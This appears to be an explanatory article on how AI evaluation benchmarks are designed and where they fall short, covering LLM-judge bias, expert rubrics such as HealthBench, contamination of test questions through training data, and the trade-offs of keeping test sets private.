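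Wrong reference answers account for a larger share of a model's failures as the model improves. Suppose 25 of 500 reference answers are wrong, so that a correct response to those questions always fails. A model that solves 60 per cent of the other 475 fails 215 items, and the wrong answers cause 12 per cent of those failures. A model that solves 98 per cent fails only 34 or 35, and the wrong answers cause more than 70 per cent. OpenAI points out that better models also make these errors easier to find, because they can check far more test items than people have time for.

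### Real prompts and an LLM judge

Developers can test a model without an answer key by taking prompts from real users and having a language model judge the responses. Arena-Hard and WildBench, two benchmarks from 2024, work this way but select their prompts differently.

Li, Chiang and colleagues built the Arena-Hard benchmark from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). They removed duplicates, longer conversations and anything not in English, then sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo scored each prompt from zero to seven, giving one point for each quality it showed, such as being specific or requiring expert knowledge. They dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five, then took two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored high,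 while flirting by text message scored low.

To score a model, a judge compares each of its responses with one from an early version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own solution, then states on a five-point scale which response it prefers and how strongly. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, because judges can favour a response for its position. Fitting a Bradley-Terry statistical model to the resulting 1,000 verdicts gives the score. The test cost about $20 per model, whereas GPQA, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions by experts, cost over $120,000 to write.

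*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to the mix of requests in its source, the million conversations of WildChat. The researchers removed toxic, repetitive, non-English, very short and very long requests, and kept only the last conversation from each device. Three language models rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the researchers dropped those that all three rated easy. They sampled 1,500 of the rest in roughly the original proportions, and human reviewers cut these to 1,024. By the researchers' count, coding and debugging make up over 57 per cent of Arena-Hard, far more than in ordinary ChatGPT use.

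WildBench gives the judge a checklist of five to ten questions for each task. Two language models draft the checklist, and people review it. One user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with plenty of data and references to ancient Indian history, and the checklist has a question about each of these requirements. The judge can grade a response from 1 to 10 or compare it with responses from three other models. In the comparisons, a much better response earns 1 point and a slightly better one earns 0.5. A slight win becomes a tie if the winning response is longer by more than a set number of characters.

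Filtering for difficulty makes both benchmarks better for distinguishing between models. When Li and colleagues applied their method to WildChat, the resulting model ranking had a 91.5 per cent correlation with Arena's. With 250 randomly chosen WildChat prompts, the correlation was only 45.5 per cent, since most models can handle a simple request. But because the filters remove users' easy questions, neither score estimates how often a model satisfies its users. Both benchmarks also lack the questions that were missing from the logs.

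Both teams tested their benchmarks mainly by comparing the results with Arena's votes. For the top-ranking models, WildBench's comparison score correlated at 0.98 with Arena's ratings on hard tasks. The 98.6 per cent reported for Arena-Hard comes from a comparison made after the researchers corrected both its scores and the votes for style. These are good results for an inexpensive way to predict what visitors will prefer. They are weaker evidence that the judge recognizes correct answers, because a judge that preferred the same confident mistakes as visitors would agree with them even more often.

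### What judges favour

Li and colleagues measured how style affects scores on Arena-Hard by giving Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about how to write. They scored its answers with and without a correction for length, headings, lists and bold text.

| Instruction to the model | Score | Score corrected for style |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |
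| Use formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Avoid formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking the same model for more detail raised its score by 9 points. The correction removed that advantage, and Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't raise a corrected score by adding length or formatting. But if the instructions changed only the style, a perfect correction would give all five versions the same score. After correction, the heavily formatted version scored almost 7 points below the original, so the correction may lower the scores of models that use a lot of formatting too much.

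Judges can also favour models that resemble them. In the experiment by Bansal and Maini described earlier, replacing GPT-4o with Claude as the judge changed the gap between the two trained copies by 88 points on Arena's rating scale, a large change compared with the gaps between leading models.

The judge's ability also matters. Li and colleagues measured agreement between Arena-Hard and Arena's votes as the share of model pairs that both confidently ranked in the same order, minus the share they confidently ranked in opposite orders. Agreement was 90.9 per cent with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but only 66.7 per cent with Claude 3 Opus and 65.6 per cent with Llama 3 70B. Combining the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 91.5 per cent and reduced the bias towards OpenAI's models.

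These judges are now old, but newer ones still make serious mistakes. In the test with planted errors by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose between two revisions written by Gemini 3 Flash. When only one revision had fixed the error, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked that revision just 54.6 per cent of the time.

### Tasks graded by experts' standards

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark from 2025, has the judge apply criteria written by doctors. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a user's message that the model must answer. The conversations were designed to be realistic, but language models generated most of them from situations the physicians had listed, according to *Medmarks* (2026). Others came from the physicians' attempts to make models fail and from common Google searches about health.

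The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, almost ten per conversation. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion describes something a response should or shouldn't do and is worth a positive or negative number of points. TechRound reports that a criterion can be worth up to 10 points. Suppose a user describes chest pain. A response might earn 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms, but lose 8 for suggesting he try an antacid first. If it recommends both the ambulance and the antacid but doesn't ask about other symptoms, it gets 2 of the 15 available points, a score of 0.13.

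GPT-4.1 grades which criteria a response meets. OpenAI found that the model's grades agreed with doctors' about as well as doctors agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. GPT-4.1 is therefore a reasonable substitute for one doctor, but it could still have a consistent bias, such as giving credit too easily to a certain style of writing.

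The same article reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored doctors who answered the questions themselves. GPT-4.1 was therefore grading some of its own responses. A detailed response also has more chances to meet criteria than the brief one a busy doctor might write, even if both would lead the patient to do the same thing. The result is good evidence that these models can write thorough answers to medical questions, but weaker evidence that they can examine a patient or notice what the patient has left out.

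OpenAI followed it in April 2026 with *HealthBench Professional*, which covers work clinicians bring to ChatGPT: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three of them reviewed and revised each rubric. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI says GPT-5.4 outperformed doctors on this benchmark even when the doctors had unlimited time and web access. OpenAI built the test, sells the model and announced the result together with a new product, so an independent replication would be valuable. However, it chose examples partly because they were difficult for its own current models, which should have lowered those models' scores.

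GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark, uses professional tasks written in private by experts in each field. OpenAI says trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole. Grading this way can catch a report that meets every item on a checklist but is still useless. However, experts often disagree in such overall judgments, as Lv's experts did about research reports. OpenAI describes the approach as expensive but increasingly necessary.

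CursorBench also uses realistic tasks. It scores whether the code works, the quality of the code, and the model's behaviour during the session. Its reference solutions change a median of 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and a related multilingual benchmark. However, Cursor's engineers may work differently from its customers, and the company uses this benchmark to advertise its own models.

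### How test questions get into training

The simplest way for test questions to enter training data is through the web. Bansal and Maini point out that the MATH benchmark came from published mathematics contests, and that MMLU drew on practice papers for university entrance and medical licensing exams. SWE-bench Verified is even more exposed, because the original fixes are in popular open-source software that model developers train on.

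Chatbot users can leak questions too. A teacher who tries an unpublished exam question in a personal ChatGPT account with the default settings allows OpenAI to train on it. If she corrects a wrong answer, the log also contains the right one. Professional evaluators can avoid this by using an API account, but they must still send their secret questions to the company whose model they are testing. WildBench had a related problem because its prompts came from WildChat, a log that other developers might train on. Lin and colleagues arranged for WildChat's team to leave the test tasks out of the public collection, but OpenAI's models had already received those prompts when users first typed them.

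Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on its questions. If a developer trains several versions on different mixtures of data and keeps the one with the highest score, luck inflates that score, as it does in private testing on Arena. The developer will also tend to choose the mixture most similar to the test in subjects and format.

### Detecting leaked questions

The most direct way to check whether a model has memorized a test is to see whether it can recite it. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models this way on every problem in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given the solution and had 15 turns to get the other model to produce details of it. One judge looked for information that the model could only have remembered, and a second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed that information itself.

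Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and the exact fix when given only the problem's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short hint. This proves that all three models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from it.

Success on an almost impossible task is another sign that a model may have memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one problem, the tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that setting. If all 31 successes came from memory, they would account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, compared with the 6 points by which the best score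 had risen in the previous six months.

Evaluators can also change a question slightly. If the woman in the tax example earned 45,000, she would owe 7,000. A model that still answers 6,000 has probably memorized the old question. Bansal and Maini cite several studies in which models did significantly worse on altered versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A drop shows that the original score was a poor guide to performance on similar questions, but it doesn't prove leakage, since the new version may be harder.

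To prevent leaks, authors can put their test files behind a password or add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that marks a document as test material. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the documents that contain it. The canary string works only if developers search for it and nobody has copied the questions without the string.

### The price of secrecy

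Keeping the questions private gives better protection, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the 300 problems it originally commissioned. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI can see those problems and all but 50 of the solutions, and Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about OpenAI's role, which Epoch AI disclosed only around the announcement of the o3 model. OpenAI's competitors had no such access, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems.

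Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 problems in the corrected set, so outside mathematicians had little chance of noticing that so many needed repair. SWE-bench Pro's tasks were open enough for a programmer with no connection to OpenAI to audit them, although he says he got no reply when he reported the faults. Bansal and Maini suggest that private evaluators should at least publicly disclose their financial ties to the companies they test.

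Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from leaks. Lin and colleagues released two versions of WildBench within about two months, and Cursor keeps making CursorBench harder as its engineers delegate larger tasks. But scores from different versions aren't comparable. Someone who compared a FrontierMath score from April 2026 with one from July would mistake some of the effect of the corrected answer key for progress in mathematics.

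### What each design captures

None of these designs includes the person who needed the answer. HealthBench can deduct points for advice that might delay treatment, but nobody finds out whether a patient went to hospital. A coding benchmark runs its tests once, so it can miss a badly designed fix that causes trouble only when another programmer has to change the code.

| Design | Correctness | Relevance to users | Satisfaction | Later consequences |
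|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions with an answer key | Checks the result well if the key is right; mostly ignores the reasoning | Limited to requests with a checkable answer | Not measured | Not measured |
| Real prompts with an LLM judge | Depends on what the judge can recognize | Real requests, but mostly difficult ones in English | Predicts the votes of Arena's visitors; the original users don't rate the responses | Not measured |
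| Realistic tasks graded by experts' standards | Covers what experts put in the rubric or notice in the work | High for the jobs covered, though some conversations are synthetic | Reflects what experts think users need | Can penalize foreseeable harm, but doesn't follow what happens |
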